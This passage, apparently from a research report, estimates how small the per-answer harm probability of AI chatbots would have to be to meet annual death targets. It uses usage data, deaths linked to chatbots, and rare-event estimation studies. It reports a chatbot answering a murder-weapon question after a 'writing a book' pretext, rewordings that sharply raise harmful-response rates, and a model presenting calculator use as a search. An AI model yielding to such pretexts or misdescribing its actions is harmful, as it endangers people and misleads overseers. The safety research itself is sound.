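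The voting rule is the main reason the formula tolerates such a high error rate per image, and the rule assumes that errors in different images are independent. By the same formula, a target of one in a billion, the aviation limit for catastrophes, would allow the network to miss the sign in about 2% of images. It is hard to believe that 12 images from a network with a 2% error rate could be that reliable.

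Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, since they show the same scene moments apart. In the extreme case, the network either recognises a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. With a miss probability of 0.124 per image, the system would then miss 12.4% of signs, 620 times the target. Voting would not reduce the miss rate, so the miss probability per image would itself have to meet the target of 2 in 10,000.

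A much milder correlation also invalidates the result. Suppose that on one approach in 100, the sun shines into the camera and the network misses the sign in 90% of images. On the other approaches it misses the sign in 9.2% of images, so its average miss rate is still the required 10%. The system would miss almost every sign in that light, or about one sign in 100 overall. That is 50 times the target, even though the network meets the requirement for single images.

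Pai defends the calculation by saying that it assumes independence only to set the requirements. Engineers must then check the finished system against all of them, including the original 2 in 10,000, using realistic sequences of images. This would catch the problem with the sun, but it removes much of the benefit of the conversion. Because the misses aren't independent, the developer can't rely on a test of single images, and someone still has to measure a rare failure directly. Even with no failures, it would take about 15,000 taxi operations to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

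The AI equivalent would be to check each answer 12 times and withhold it if enough of the checks found a problem. If all 12 checks used the same model, they would tend to make the same mistakes. Different models, or checks that look for different things, might be more independent, but an operator would have to show this on dangerous answers.

Two other choices affect the number. The earlier assessment used a different approximation and required only 5 detections, which allowed a miss probability of 0.19. Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms and misclassified signs, which the paper says makes its requirements too optimistic.

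### Daily limits for water and launch limits for rockets

A common benchmark for drinking water allows each consumer a one-in-10,000 chance of infection per year, which divided by 365 is about 2.7 in 10 million per day. The length of the accounting period matters because the annual and daily limits are equivalent only if the risk is the same every day.

The argument for a daily limit is that a yearly average can hide a short period of high risk. Suppose the risk of infection from tap water is one in 10 million on most days, but heavy rain overwhelms the treatment works on one day and raises it to 5 in 100,000. The supplier still meets the annual target, because the total for the year is about 0.9 in 10,000. But on the day of the rain the risk is about 180 times the daily limit, and about 50 people in a city of a million would be infected. A daily limit gives the supplier a reason to prepare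 for such days.

For AI, the illustrative budget of 8,000 deaths a year comes to about 22 a day. A new method of getting past the filter might cause 500 expected deaths in a day before the operator could block it, yet the yearly total might still be within the budget. Like any budget divided in advance, a daily limit leads to extra refusals. These seem reasonable for dangers that the operator could stop quickly, but less so for ordinary variation in traffic.

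The water benchmark also covers infections, not deaths. If one infection in 1,000 were fatal, a one-in-10,000 risk of infection would be a one-in-10-million risk of death. The benchmark would then be ten times stricter than HSE's one in a million, although comparing the two figures directly would make it look 100 times more lenient.

Rocket launches have the opposite problem, because their limit is set per launch, not per year. US rules for commercial launches limit any one member of the public's risk of death or serious injury to one in a million per launch. The yearly risk to someone who lives near a launch site therefore depends on the number of launches. If each launch exposed the same person to the maximum allowed risk, 100 launches in a year would add up to a risk of one in 10,000.

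If a refusal cutoff stays the same while traffic grows, the total yearly risk can grow too, as it can with a fixed limit per launch. A launch site could fix this by also setting a yearly limit. With a yearly limit of one in a million and 100 equally risky launches, the limit for each launch would be one in 100 million. The site can divide the yearly limit this way because it knows its launch schedule. It can also work out who lives under the flight path, whereas an AI operator doesn't know which bystanders its answers might reach.

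### What AI answers lack

All these conversions depend on counting something. Airlines count flight hours, plants record how often the pressure rises, and launch sites count launches. AI operators can count their answers at least as precisely. But the process-safety method depends most on the number of demands, which here are the dangerous requests the filter has to stop, and an operator knows that number only through the filter's own judgements. If the filter doesn't recognise a new kind of dangerous request, the operator will underestimate both demands and failures.

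The methods also need demand rates that are fairly stable, or at least independent of the safeguard. A faulty valve doesn't make pressure rise more often, but people who want dangerous answers will send more requests to a system once they learn that its filter has a weakness, and fewer to one that reliably refuses. The demand rate and the probability of failure in the basic relation would then rise together. If the probability of failure doubled and this attracted three times as many dangerous requests, there would be six times as many accidents.

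Finally, engineers can test most of the failures they count. They can open a valve or show a network thousands of signs, and everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. AI developers can similarly test refusals by giving a filter questions that experts have labelled as dangerous, but they can't test whether a released answer would have led to a death. Aviation also has decades of experience. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because the resulting level of safety has proved acceptable in service, and it credits fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as the numbers.

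The FAA sometimes does without a probability when it cannot calculate one. It exempts emergency exits and lighting from the general probability requirements because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. Instead, it requires specific design features or proof that the equipment is reliable. Koessler and colleagues recommend something similar for AI companies. Because they consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, they would use risk limits mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Companies would then make most of their decisions by testing for those capabilities. When nobody can yet estimate how likely a kind of answer is to lead to a death, using an annual target this way may be more realistic than converting it into a refusal cutoff.

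## What usage and injury records say about exposure

AI companies can count the answers they release, but the latest public total for ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, dates from mid-2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's data on consumer accounts and found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the product by July 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025) reproduces the paper's message counts of 451 million a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million in June 2025.

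At the June 2025 rate, users would send about 960 billion messages a year, so the round figure of a trillion answers was about right for one company's consumer product in 2025. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the average user sent nearly four messages a day. That is about 1,370 a year, more than the 1,000 assumed in the illustrative case.

A Bloomberg report of December 2026, relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, put ChatGPT at more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February. The market research firm Sensor Tower, cited in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, made a similar outside estimate, but it counted monthly users of the app. Fortune (2026) put Google's Gemini app above 750 million monthly users in February, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy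 Takes Shape* put Anthropic's Claude at 56 million in the second quarter. Adding these figures together would count many people twice.

ChatGPT receives roughly 1.6 trillion messages a year if its 1.2 billion users in late 2026 each send as many as users did in mid-2025. The total could be higher, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* says the service gained 200 million users in two months that autumn, and these new users presumably lower the average.

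The other way to estimate total messages starts from a claim by Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer product for ChatGPT, that ChatGPT search queries have reached 20% of Google's. Estimates from Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, imply about 13.7 billion Google searches a day. A fifth of that is 2.7 billion, slightly more than the daily total of all ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. Ahrefs classed between 24% and 65% of ChatGPT use as search, depending on the definition, which would put the total between 1.5 and 4.2 trillion messages a year. This is weak evidence because, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), Fry counted only queries that trigger a web search and didn't say where the Google figure came from.

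Both methods suggest that ChatGPT alone has passed the trillion messages a year used as an illustration. For all assistants together, 3 trillion messages a year is a reasonable central guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### What a message leaves out

A message is something a person types or says to a chatbot. The conversion depends on the number of outputs that could cause harm, which is larger than the number of messages. A single request to an AI agent can lead to hundreds of steps, such as running a command or sending an email, and a filter might have to check each one.

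OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June 2026 Codex, the company's coding agent, produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The tenth of firms with the heaviest use generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the company's main public series on how people use ChatGPT, excludes both enterprise accounts and Codex.

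The message counts also leave out automated calls from other companies' software and answers from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The developers of these models can't count the answers or block them with a filter on a central service.

The baseline study also excluded logged-out users and everyone under 18, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At least five of the suicides that families or reporters have linked to chatbots were of children aged 13 to 17, so the best study of use has no data on a group that may be at unusually high risk.

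### Heavy users, patients and people in crisis

Some people use ChatGPT much more than others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper with the main title *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median user had 60 conversations, but a minority with very many raised the mean to 162. A quarter had more than 193. These totals cover histories of different lengths, so they don't give a yearly rate. The participants were also online gig workers whom the researchers paid for their data.

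*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured how long 981 participants used ChatGPT each day over four weeks. The average was 5.3 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes. Usage probably varies less in a trial like this than it does outside one, because every participant has to use the chatbot and few will use it all day.

Some people outside trials use chatbots very heavily. A forensic psychologist testified that a man in Maine who killed his wife in February 2025 had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day. At one answer a minute, 14 hours every day would be about 307,000 answers a year, close to the 350,000 assumed earlier for the most extreme user. The next table gives the limits that would keep three kinds of user within an annual target of one in a million, counting only harm to themselves.

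| User | Answers a year | Limit on the mean chance that an answer kills its user |
|---|---|---|
| Average ChatGPT user, mid-2025 | 1,370 | 0.7 in a billion |
| User with the same ratio to the average as the trial's heaviest | 7,000 | 0.14 in a billion |
| User with one answer a minute for 14 hours a day | 307,000 | 0.003 in a billion |

Exposure also depends on what people ask about. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare, which would be about 70 a year for the average user. The invented patient's 50 questions a year about medicines is therefore a fairly ordinary number, although few people would ask only about medicines.

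Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that Americans who live at least half an hour's drive from a hospital send about 600,000 healthcare messages a week, and that seven in ten messages arrive outside clinic hours. These people may be more likely to act on a wrong answer because they have nobody to check it with. They also lose more if the system refuses to answer.

Estimates of emotional use vary with the definition. UNU reports that 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% in a broader class called "Expressing", which also includes play. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that such conversations had grown to roughly a fifth or more in all four countries. They also cite *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which analysed over 3 million conversations and found that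 a small group of users accounts for much of the emotional use. Averaged over all users, each person sends 26 messages a year about relationships and reflection. If a tenth of users sent all of these messages, each of them would send about 260 a year.

People in crisis are a much smaller group. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people. At the same rate, the number would be 1.8 million in late 2026.

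Such small percentages are hard to measure. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce 800,000 false alarms a week, two thirds of the number OpenAI reported. How many people the weekly figure represents over a year is also unclear. The total would be 1.2 million if the same people returned every week and 62 million if they were always different. An annual target of one in a million would allow the answers to cause between 1 and 62 deaths a year in this group.

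### Deaths on record

News reports, police statements and lawsuits have linked chatbots to at least 41 deaths between March 2023 and August 2026. This new tally of published cases includes every death that somebody has publicly connected with a chatbot, however weakly. Roughly half of the dead were chatbot users, most of whom died by suicide. The other half were victims of people who had used a chatbot.

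The 41 deaths occurred in 29 events, an average of 1.4 deaths per event. Eight of them occurred in the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. This average is the nearest thing to a measured severity, and it suggests that one death per harmful event was a fair approximation for the harms seen so far.

At least six of the people whom users killed, or allegedly killed, were the users' relatives or housemates. This also raises a problem with the calculation for bystanders, which treated the victim as someone drawn at random from the world's population. For this kind of harm, the most exposed bystander probably lives with a heavy user who is becoming delusional or violent. That bystander's exposure depends on the user's AI use, so a record of the answers the bystander receives wouldn't show it.

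Each kind of record has its own way of missing deaths.

| Record | What gets into it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Deaths whose families find the chat logs and hire a lawyer | Allegations from one side until a trial; a settlement usually leaves the cause undecided |
| Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database | Mostly events that journalists have covered | Depend on press interest; one entry may cover one death or several |
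| Coroners' findings and death certificates | In countries with good registration, nearly every death | Record the medical cause and often the intent, but the standard statistics have no category for chatbot advice |
| Company disclosures | Conversations that a company's classifiers or staff notice | The company rarely learns what happened to the user afterwards |

Coroners' records have the best coverage, but even if chat logs are used as evidence at an inquest, national statistics usually show only a suicide, an assault or a poisoning. Lawsuits contain the most detail about the answers, but they arrive late. The family of a Seattle woman who died of a seizure in February 2026 sued OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication and planned how to do it.

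The Seattle case is the only one of the 41 that involves advice about prescribed treatment, even though healthcare is one of the more common subjects. Perhaps bad medical answers rarely kill, but it seems at least as likely that nobody notices when they do. A death after a wrong dose looks like any other patient's death, while a disturbing conversation on a dead teenager's phone attracts attention.

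### Using a chatbot and dying because of it

Few of the recorded cases come close to showing that withholding an answer would have prevented the death, and in some the chatbot mainly provided evidence. Florida prosecutors said that a man accused of killing two doctoral students in April 2026 had asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. The question may help show intent, but nothing suggests that the answer caused the deaths.

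OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the attack. Staff debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. If the company made a mistake, it was a failure to warn, which a refusal cutoff can't prevent.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide in April 2025, is a harder case. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI replies that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be largely true. A court can decide whether the company is legally responsible without estimating the probability that he would otherwise have lived or identifying the answer that made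 the difference, and there may be no such answer in a conversation lasting months.

The fact that someone who died by suicide had used a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 108,000 such deaths among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. As use spreads, investigators will find chat logs on the phones of a large share of people who die from any cause.

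The annual target would allow 1,200 deaths a year among these users, about 1% of the 108,000. National suicide rates often change by more than that from one year to the next, for reasons nobody fully understands. ChatGPT could therefore be causing or preventing 1,200 suicides a year without anyone being able to see it in the statistics. None of these records include people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line.

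### The allowed average with measured inputs

The next table shows the worldwide limit recomputed with the same annual target of one in a million, exposed population of 8 billion and 100% share of the target.

| | Strictest | Central | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a year | 30 trillion | 3 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Deaths per harmful event | 10 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Allowed average, in expected deaths per billion answers | 0.27 | 2.7 | 8 |
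| Limit on the mean harm probability | 0.027 in a billion | 1.9 in a billion | 8 in a billion |

The lenient column is the illustrative case, which is now out of date because traffic has grown. The strict column is based on two assumptions that have no data behind them. The first is that each of 3 trillion messages leads to ten outputs on average, to allow for agents. The second is that rare large events raise the average severity to ten deaths per harmful event, as they would if one such event in 1,000 killed about 9,000 people.

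Limits on the probability of harm vary by a factor of 300. Including harm to the user widens the range, because the person with 307,000 answers a year needs a limit about 1/2,500 of the lenient one. Most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as an answer and whom to protect, so better counts of ordinary messages would do little to reduce it.

### Recorded deaths per answer

The tally includes 17 deaths in 2025 that people have linked to ChatGPT. Dividing them by the year's roughly 960 billion messages gives about 18 deaths per trillion messages. The allowed average for that volume is about 450 times higher. If ChatGPT had caused all 17 deaths and the tally were complete, the service would have been far within the worldwide limit.

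That rate may be much too low. Lawsuits filed in 2026 revealed more deaths from 2025, and the parents of one young woman did not discover her conversations with ChatGPT until five months after she died. Deaths in countries with less press coverage and fewer lawyers are presumably missing too, and OpenAI reports that most of its users now mainly use a language other than English.

The tally could also be too high, since it counts a death in full even if the person would very probably have died anyway. This overcounting partly offsets the deaths missing from the records, but nobody knows the size of either error. If AI answers caused a fifth of the recorded deaths, and the records included only one in 100 of the deaths that answers caused, the true number of deaths caused by answers in 2025 would be about 340.

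Counting only users makes the margin much smaller. Of the 17 people, 13 had used ChatGPT themselves. An annual target of one in a million would allow 700 deaths a year among 700 million users, about 54 times the 13 in the records. The true number could exceed 700 if the records missed more than 98% of such deaths, which is possible for deaths involving medical advice.

The service might already have exceeded the target for people in crisis. At least nine of the 13 deaths were suicides. Among people with explicit signs of suicidal intent, the target would allow between 1 and 62 deaths a year, depending on whether the group is nearer 1.2 million or 62 million people. OpenAI's classifier might not have flagged all nine people, and the answers may not have caused all nine deaths. But if the group is near 1.2 million, even two or three deaths caused by answers would exceed the target. HSE met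 the same problem in gas safety.

A lower refusal cutoff may not be the right remedy for this group. Crisis conversations often continue for months, so the danger may build up over many answers that each look harmless. An abrupt refusal could also harm someone who has nobody else to talk to.

### What the records cannot contain

As far as anyone knows, no AI answer has yet led to a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, but this record only weakly limits the risk. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. Assistants have probably given about 3 trillion answers since 2022, so the limit is about one catastrophe per trillion answers. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that is one expected death per million answers, about 375 times the central allowed average.

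The calculation also assumes that future answers will be as dangerous as past ones, although newer models can help with tasks that older ones could not. In one lawsuit, the father of a man who died by suicide in October 2025 alleges that conversations with Gemini had earlier led his son to attempt an attack near Miami's airport that could have killed many people. If the attack had succeeded, the average severity of the recorded events might be very different.

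Answers that systems already refuse leave even less evidence. While the filter in the four-group example works, the death records contain no information about the million answers it withholds, so an operator who looked only at those records might conclude that the filter was unnecessary.

Records occasionally show what happened after a user got around a refusal. Before a teenager in Wales killed his mother in October 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss which weapon would be better for murder, then answered when he claimed to be writing a book. This case doesn't show that she would have lived if the chatbot had refused again. To choose a cutoff, an operator needs to know the risk of the answers just above and just below it. The records contain no outcomes for answers above the cutoff. For answers below it, the operator can't use the records to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from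 one in a million unless someone traces individual deaths to individual answers.

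## Experiments on measuring very small harm probabilities

Experiments might distinguish small risks better than death records do, because a developer can ask a model the same question thousands of times or replay a million conversations. But most experiments measure how often a model writes something that a judge labels harmful, and a judge can label an answer harmful even if it has almost no chance of killing anyone. A refusal filter instead has to estimate what will happen if somebody reads an answer that has already been written.

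### The 3/n rule

The simplest experiment would be to release n answers of one kind and count the deaths. If each answer independently has a probability p of causing a death, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if no deaths are seen, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, as it was earlier for catastrophes.

A developer would need about 375 million answers without a death to show that the mean harm probability is below 8 in a billion, the limit in the illustrative case. If one death occurred, the developer would need about 590 million answers. Showing that the mean is below the average user's limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion answers without a death.

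It is much easier to tell one in a million from one in a billion. If the true probability is one in a billion, 3 million answers will almost certainly produce no deaths, which is enough to rule out one in a million. The developer would then know that the risk was below one in a million, but not how far below. This also works only for a group of similar answers, because a single answer is given once and can only show whether somebody died that time.

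Two papers from 1993 made the general case that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, concluded that standard statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, have the same problem. They also questioned the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

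*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that the strictest reliability requirements are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating such reliability is more often the problem than achieving it. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) recalled that the immediate trigger for the 1993 paper was a requirement of less than one failure per billion hours or cycles for some safety-critical systems. The IEC's standard for safety functions still recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

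A record without failures also gives less assurance about the future than it seems to. If every value of the failure probability p was equally plausible at the start, after n trials without a failure the chance that the next n will also have none is only about 50%.

The objection about testing time is weaker for AI, because a service that gives a trillion answers a year gives 375 million in a little over three hours. Offline testing is also affordable. In an example by Broadwater, generating and judging 11,250 responses costs about $0.95. At that price, 375 million would cost about $32,000, although larger models and better judges would cost more.

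Failures are hard to detect. Nobody learns within three hours whether an answer has led to a death, so a test has to use a judge, usually another language model. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless responses. In a test of 375 million responses with a true failure rate of 8 in a billion, it would raise about 375,000 false alarms and find at most about three real failures. People would have to check every flagged response. If the judge failed to recognise one kind of danger, running more trials would not reveal it.

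### What counts as a failure

Broadwater's experiment with 90 safety-related prompts gives an idea of how much the estimated failure rate depends on the judge. The table shows the expected failures per 100,000 responses under three definitions of failure, based on 100 responses to each prompt, or 9,000 per model.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
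| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or a missed refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, a missed refusal or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma looks worse under every definition, but by a factor that ranges from 2.5 to more than 11. On a conventional test with three responses per prompt, the two models had almost the same safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1.

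The second definition is an especially weak proxy for death. The judge recorded a missed refusal whenever a model didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request, so a response that changed the subject and contained no harmful instructions could still count as a failure.

Broadwater reviewed 100 of the judge's labels by hand. Even if all 100 were right, the 3/n rule would allow an error rate of up to 3%. A check this small is tolerable when the failure rate is 20%, but useless when it is one in a million, because the judge's errors could far outnumber the real failures.

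The 9,000 responses came from only 90 prompts, each answered 100 times, and repeated responses to one prompt provide little information about other prompts. The sample size is therefore closer to 90 when estimating the chance that a new prompt of the same kind causes trouble. If a model had answered all 9,000 times without a failure, the upper limit on that chance would be about one in 30, compared with the one in 3,000 that the rule gives if every response is counted separately.

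### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to avoid huge tests by extrapolating from small ones. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording whether a response was bad, as a normal test does. A query that has never produced a bad response can still have a measurable elicitation probability, because a language model assigns a probability to every text it could write.

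The forecast uses the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among n queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns this curve into a straight line against log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

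To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, then compared the forecast with the true maximum. In most of these tests, the unwanted behaviour was one specific sentence containing harmful information, because calculating its probability takes little computation.

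Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk over 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For forecasts of the highest elicitation probability, the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 (2.4 on the same scale). The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%.

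Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were correct to within a factor of ten, yet the average error was a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. An operator who relied on one forecast for one kind of danger could not know which group it was in.

The forecasts did better in an experiment closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each query and checked whether a key piece of information appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. However, this experiment tested fewer queries, and much of the risk came from outputs likely enough to appear in 100 responses.

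### From 90,000 queries to a trillion answers

A trillion is about 11 million times 90,000. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, but they expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since they would only have to extend the line on the graph slightly.

Small errors in the slope can matter more over that distance. Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶. Under the formula, the 6 in the exponent shrinks by a fixed percentage each time the number of queries rises tenfold. The next table compares two slopes that would be hard to tell apart with ten data points.

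| Number of queries | Highest probability if the exponent shrinks by 5% per tenfold rise | Highest probability if it shrinks by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 72,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 210 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of less than four at 100,000 queries and nearly 30 at a trillion.

The gap is smaller for rare kinds of request. The queries in the study were all attempts to get dangerous information, so their number should be compared with the number of such attempts in a year. If one answer in a million responds to such an attempt, a trillion answers include a million attempts, only 11 times as many as Jones and colleagues tested. An operator would then have to know how many attempts there are, just as an engineer has to count the demands on a safety valve. The forecast also assumes that future queries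 resemble those in the test, which may not be true if hostile users adapt.

A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), describes fine-tuning a model so that a line fitted to a few of its risk scores better predicts its worst cases. The training applies a correction only when it would also lower the risk score for that task. This might make extrapolation more reliable for the kinds of task used in training, but a new kind of misuse may not follow the same line.

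### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Testing random answers is inefficient when a few answers carry most of the risk. In the four-group example, a random sample of 375 million answers would include only about 375 of the most dangerous kind, which would account for about nine tenths of the expected deaths. An evaluator who could find those answers directly would learn nearly as much by testing 375 of them.

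In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the responses a model might give to one query. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy that gives harmful responses much more often. They then sample from the copy and weight each response by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. If the copy gives a certain harmful response 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. A few hundred samples are then enough to estimate a probability that would otherwise require millions.

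With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, though the comparison excluded queries for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful response. The comparison also can't confirm their much lower estimates, such as one of 5 in a trillion, because 10,000 samples will almost never contain such a rare response.

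Their most worrying result for a refusal cutoff is that rewording a query can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. They had another model rewrite 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the original wording had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 model, while the most effective rewrite had about a one-in-five chance. A harm predictor built from a language model might be just as sensitive to the wording of an answer. If so, it could rate two versions of the same advice on opposite sides of any plausible cutoff.

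### Reaching one in a billion

The closest experimental evidence at the right scale is in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), which studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The experiments used very small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as its top choice for the next token. This event has nothing to do with harm, but using it allowed the estimates to be compared with known probabilities.

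The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a case must pass nine thresholds to count as the event, and one in ten of the remaining cases passes each threshold, the event's probability is one in a billion. At each threshold, the program discards the cases that fall short and makes varied copies of the rest, so it can estimate this probability without generating a billion cases.

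Existing methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and estimated a probability of zero. Another existing method, which recombined parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the rarest events. The new method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that overestimated could do better. A developer of a refusal filter would also have to decide how heavily to penalize underestimates, since a filter that estimates zero risk for a deadly answer will release it at any cutoff.

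Splitting an event this way requires a score that rises as the event gets closer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studied runaway responses, for which length or repetition provides such a score. The study used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extreme cases, and its method needs no access to a model's internals. It tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

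The researchers generated the prompts artificially, and the estimates varied substantially with the method they used. They therefore describe the probabilities as "controlled reference measures" rather than estimates of what happens in deployment. It is unclear whether a similar score exists for fatal advice. A 5,000-word response is halfway to 10,000 words, but it is hard to say how close advice about a medicine's dose is to being fatal, since the same advice may be safe for one patient and deadly for another.

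### Replaying real conversations

By contrast, OpenAI's method uses realistic conversations but has limited ability to measure rare events. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier model, removed its last response and had a new model write a replacement. They used another model to label 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the predicted rates with those after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

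OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses but found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

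For deaths, the main limit is sample size. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The allowed average of 8 in a billion is 625 times lower. If 1.3 million answers each had that harm probability, they would cause about 0.01 deaths on average, so even a perfect record of the outcomes would probably contain none. The conversations also exclude enterprise accounts, other companies' software and anything with an attached file.

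### The most cautious plausible theory

If nobody can measure the risk of a single answer directly, a predictor has to infer it from theories about how the world works, and it may assign the correct theory a low probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* therefore proposes a guardrail that uses the highest harm probability implied by any theory that is still plausible given the data, rather than an average across theories. The guardrail refuses if this probability exceeds the cutoff.

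The paper proves that, if the data are independent samples from an unchanging source, then after enough observations the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. The proof gives no bound on how many observations are needed.

A second result covers changing conditions, which are more realistic for AI. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction λ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. (The paper calls this fraction α, a symbol already used here for a refusal threshold.) Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of w, and the developer accepts a probability δ that the guarantee fails. If λ is less than δ · w, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, so the highest harm probability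 in the set is never below the true one.

This guarantee requires a tiny λ if the true theory seemed unlikely at first. If the true theory had a prior weight of one in a million, 95% confidence requires λ to be below 5 in 100 million. The guardrail then has to account for almost any theory with more than that weight.

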